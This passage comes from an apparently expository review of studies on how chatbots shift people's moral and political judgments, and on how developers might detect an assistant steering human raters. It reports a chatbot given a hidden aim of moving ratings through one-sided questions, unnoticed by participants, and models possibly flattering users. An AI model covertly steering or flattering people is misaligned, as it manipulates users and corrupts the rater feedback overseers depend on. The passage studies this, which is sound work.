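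The comparison also lacks a group that discussed the misdeeds with a chatbot that had no target. Thinking about a manager's favouritism for five minutes might moderate a harsh rating no matter who the participant is talking to.

Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. These ratings did not fall significantly when the chatbot pushed for leniency. People may see punishment as a separate matter, or they may have changed only the rating under discussion without updating related judgments. A tool that looks for inconsistencies could flag changes of mind that are limited to the exact question discussed, since these are worth re-examining.

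Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude that participants didn't notice the influence. This is weak evidence, because people can notice that a chatbot is trying to influence them and still enjoy the conversation.

### Reasons or deference

Someone's rating may change because she was persuaded by a reason or because she *deferred*, which means adopting a view because an adviser holds it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to distinguish the two in three experiments in Britain. In one of their dilemmas, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

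In the first experiment, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o, which some of them believed came from a philosopher. Their answers differed by about 13 points on a 100-point scale depending on whether the advice favoured the selfish option or the generous one. The supposed author made no significant difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second experiment, 490 people answered a dilemma and then consulted a chatbot about other problems, on which it gave either sensible or useless advice. For example, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant for dealing with teammates who weren't doing their share of the work. The chatbot then gave ordinary advice on the original dilemma, and people answered it again. Those who had seen the useless advice thought much less of the chatbot but followed its final advice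 about as readily as the others did.

This could mean that people ignore the adviser and weigh the reasons. In the third experiment, 663 people received a recommendation to take the selfish option, supported in one of three ways.

| What came with the recommendation | Average change |
|---|---|
| Good reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for | About 10 points toward the selfish option |
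| No reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma | 7 points toward the selfish option |
| Absurd reasons, such as laptops becoming sentient | 7 points toward the generous option |

The 10 is an estimate from the combined average for the top two rows, assuming equal group sizes. The difference between those rows could be due to chance. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks wrong. They had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, so that result needs repeating.

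Their conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the data. The sample was large enough to detect a gap of roughly 9 points in people's final answers, so the experiment may have missed a smaller effect of the reasons. The good reasons for taking $300 over $200 are also fairly obvious, so someone who reads only the recommendation can think of them herself and respond to them, even though the chatbot gave none. A dilemma in which the best argument is hard to think of would be a better test.

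If raters treat an assistant this way, adding an explanation to each inconsistency it reports would make the assistant look more accountable without making the raters' revisions better reasoned. Showing raters the assistant's past mistakes might not help much either.

### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

A developer might try to avoid deference by forbidding the assistant to recommend anything. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested such a "thinking partner" with 200 American adults. Each participant wrote advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, someone must choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner is happy. After each dilemma, participants rated how much various values mattered to them.

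Participants received AI input only on the second dilemma. Fifty people read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations, and the other 150 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models were instructed never to settle the dilemma, and their instructions named no values.

The researchers calculated how much weight each person gave to personal values, such as success and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and care for others. People who had talked to a model shifted toward personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more on a six-point scale than those who had read the summary ($d$ = 0.37–0.51). By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model, the difference had disappeared.

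A brief shift in views can still matter to a developer, because a rater who submits a label right after such a conversation does so when the shift is largest, and the label remains after the shift fades. However, Rahman, Sadek and Desai did not score which option people's advice favoured, so they can't say whether the shift changed any decision. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, and the extra thinking time could explain part of the effect.

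All three models moved people in the same direction. The researchers suspect that the models share an emphasis on individual achievement that is common in Western countries. Talking through a career dilemma with anyone might also have the same effect, and a comparison group with human partners could test this. Either way, a developer who compared the three models only with one another would have found no difference and might have wrongly concluded that none of them influenced people.

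### Asking people for their own arguments

In a *Socratic dialogue*, the chatbot asks people to supply the arguments themselves. *Beyond argumentation* (Enríquez, 2025) tested this in two experiments at Stanford with about 5,000 participants. According to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), the chatbot prompted people for arguments supporting their positions and added no outside information.

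The first experiment was about gun regulation based on mental health. Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions significantly more than writing a reflection alone, AI help with managing emotions, or AI grammar correction. The second experiment compared the dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification. After the dialogue, people with extreme positions moderated them, gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. Only some of the effects lasted a month.

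Braley et al. (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, registered the first experiment as a test of ways to improve argument quality. In the transcripts, however, moderation was linked to considering more perspectives rather than to finding better arguments. This would be encouraging for anyone building a tool to help raters notice what they have overlooked.

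The effects were concentrated among people who had little confidence in their views, rarely talked to supporters of the other party and tended to follow cues from political leaders. These people may have had the most to gain from reflection, or they may have been the easiest to influence. Participants felt as much in control of their views as those in the comparison groups, but people who don't notice an influence would say the same. A more moderate view also isn't necessarily better, since the extreme one may be right.

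A chatbot can also combine questions with arguments of its own. Hruschka and Appel (2026) compared two chatbots that argued against participants' political views. Both left participants with less extreme views than an unrelated chat did. The one that also asked questions and accepted that people differ made participants feel warmer toward their opponents and more aware of what they might not know.

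### Why questions are not neutral

A chatbot that asks questions can still influence people by choosing what to ask about, and Teng and colleagues' chatbot worked largely this way. It was described in its instructions as a neutral coach and told to raise considerations through questions and comparisons. To lower a rating, it was to bring up the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure of the situation and whether anyone could repair the damage. To raise a rating, it was to bring up lasting harm, neglected duties and the number of people affected. These are all fair topics, so someone who read only one transcript might find nothing to object to.

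An assistant's choice of questions can have a large effect even if each question has little influence. Suppose a rater is undecided about a chatbot's blunt verdict on a user's novel. The assistant could ask how the user will feel, whether the reply could have been gentler and whether she might give up writing. It could instead ask how many publishers would reject the novel, how much time an honest answer might save her and whether flattery would respect her. If each question multiplies the odds of the conclusion it suggests by 1.5, three questions raise the chance of that conclusion from 50% to 77%. The rater would then probably reject the reply after the first set of questions and approve it after the second. As in reflective equilibrium, randomizing the order of the questions would not fix a one-sided list.

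Leaving people to reflect alone isn't a neutral baseline either. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,173 Americans who were about to discuss a policy in groups of three. Beforehand, some talked to a chatbot instructed to be strictly neutral, some wrote answers to similar questions by themselves and some watched an unrelated video. People who wrote by themselves ended up with slightly more extreme positions than people who watched the video ($d$ = 0.14), whereas Enríquez's prompts for supporting arguments had moderated people's positions. A developer should therefore compare an assistant with several alternatives, including no reflection.

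Before the conversation, the rater could list the considerations she thinks matter. Afterwards, software could show her which of these the assistant explored, which it skipped, and what others it added. A second model could ask about anything the assistant left out, much as an opponent does in debates on factual claims.

### Deliberative polls as a standard

If every conversation has some influence, a developer needs a way to tell acceptable influence from the rest. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing chatbots with deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In these polls, organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then the organizers survey them again.

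Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and chatbot behaviour from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans, each of whom rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models and rated them again. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. None of the models had instructions to persuade anyone.

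People who discussed the topic moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals, counting moves in either direction. Average support tended to shift the same way as in the polls, and this association was significant for both sets of proposals ($p$ = 0.02 and 0.01). It was not significant among people who talked about travel, but that group was only a third as large, so a similar association would have been harder to detect. The six models had similar effects.

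The argument for using polls as the standard has five steps:

1. Some influence is good, as when a chatbot tells someone a relevant fact about a policy. A standard that penalized every change of mind would penalize this too.
2. People disagree about which way opinion on taxes ought to move, so the standard should judge how views change and not where they end up.
3. A deliberative poll is a fair way to change views. Participants hear from several sides, learn about the subject and can make up their own minds, and talking with people who disagree favours no party.
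4. Opinions in these polls change mainly because of the information, reflection and discussion.
5. If a chatbot shifts opinion in the same direction as a poll, that is some evidence that its influence is acceptable. If it shifts opinion the other way, someone should find out why.

The idea that some influence is good is hard to dispute, as is the wish for a standard that opponents can share. The fairness of the polls is more open to dispute, because somebody has to write the briefing material and pick the experts. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that nobody can do this without a point of view. If the organizers overlook the best objection to a wealth tax, and models trained on similar sources overlook it too, the poll and the chatbot will agree because they share a bias. Kroner Dale and colleagues add that they have to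 assume a different random sample would have changed its views in roughly the same way.

The final step has a larger problem. The case for polls is based on their process, but the benchmark compares only their results. Suppose 100 people have an average support of 5 for a proposal, because 75 of them give it a 6 and 25 give it a 2. In a poll, the average rises to 5.5. One chatbot explains the proposal well, and everyone goes up by half a point. Another flatters people, so the 75 supporters go up to 7 and the 25 opponents go down to 1. The average is 5.5 in both cases, so the benchmark would treat the two chatbots alike, although the second widened the gap between supporters and opponents from four points to six.

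The results provide slight evidence of this. In the polls on American politics, the spread of opinion narrowed and Democrats and Republicans moved closer together. After conversations with models, the spread widened slightly, by about 0.1 points, and the gap between the parties did not shrink. The increase in spread was not significantly greater than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but did not test this explanation.

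Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. A model could also do better than a poll by supplying a fact missing from the briefing material, and its users might then move the opposite way. For these reasons, they don't want developers to train models toward a high score on the benchmark, and they recommend using it alongside tests of accuracy and balance.

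Deliberative polls haven't covered most of the judgments that raters make. A developer could run a small poll by having one group of raters discuss some contested answers with good briefing material, then checking whether the assistant moves other raters in the same direction as the discussion moved the first group. This would still compare averages, so it couldn't show whether the assistant had steered any particular rater.

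### Other tests for steering

A more direct test is to reverse the assistant's view and see how much of the effect reverses with it. Landes and colleagues' second experiment allows this calculation. Among people who had received sensible advice earlier, generous advice moved answers 6.2 points toward the generous option, and selfish advice moved them 17.6 points the other way. The part that follows the adviser is

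$$\frac{6.2 - (-17.6)}{2} = 11.9$$

points. The remaining 5.7 points went toward selfishness whichever side the adviser took, perhaps because the selfish arguments were better or because people had started out generous and had little room to become more so.

An effect that reverses when the chatbot's view is reversed isn't always steering, since there can be good arguments on both sides. Removing the arguments, as in the third experiment, helps show how much of the effect depends on them. This test is harder to apply to a thinking partner, which has no stated view to reverse. A developer could instead have it focus on the personal considerations with some people and the social ones with others.

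Li and colleagues instead compared people's final ratings. Before the group discussion, 30.1% of those who had talked to the neutral chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of those who had written alone and 17.4% of those who had watched the video. After the discussion, ratings in all three conditions had moved about the same amount from the first rating (0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale) and in about the same direction. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot did not steer people. But the discussion also brought group members' opinions closer together, which may have hidden an earlier effect of the chatbot, and a rater who submits her judgment right after talking to a chatbot has no such discussion.

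Asking people again later can show whether a change in their views has faded, but not whether a lasting change came from steering. Participants in Teng and colleagues' study kept their new ratings for two weeks, even though the chatbot had hidden its aim and chosen questions to further it. A researcher could learn more by showing people the considerations the chatbot had left out before asking whether they stood by the change.

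The researcher could also tell them how the assistant worked. Warning people in advance may not protect them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai cite experiments with writing assistants that favoured one side of a debate, in which warnings did not reduce the effect on people's attitudes. Telling people afterwards, however, gives them a chance to reverse the change. Someone who learns that the chatbot was trying to lower her rating of the manager might go back to her first answer, or she might keep the new one because she still thinks a point about the manager's motives was right.

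Her decision would need careful interpretation, because she might drop a well-founded change out of annoyance at the trick, or defend a bad one with reasons she made up afterwards, as people in choice-blindness experiments defend choices they never made. To help account for the annoyance, a comparison group could discuss the same case with an assistant that had no target, and be told so afterwards. If they took back their changes just as often, the disclosure itself would be unsettling people. The difference between the two groups' rates would measure steering better than either rate alone.
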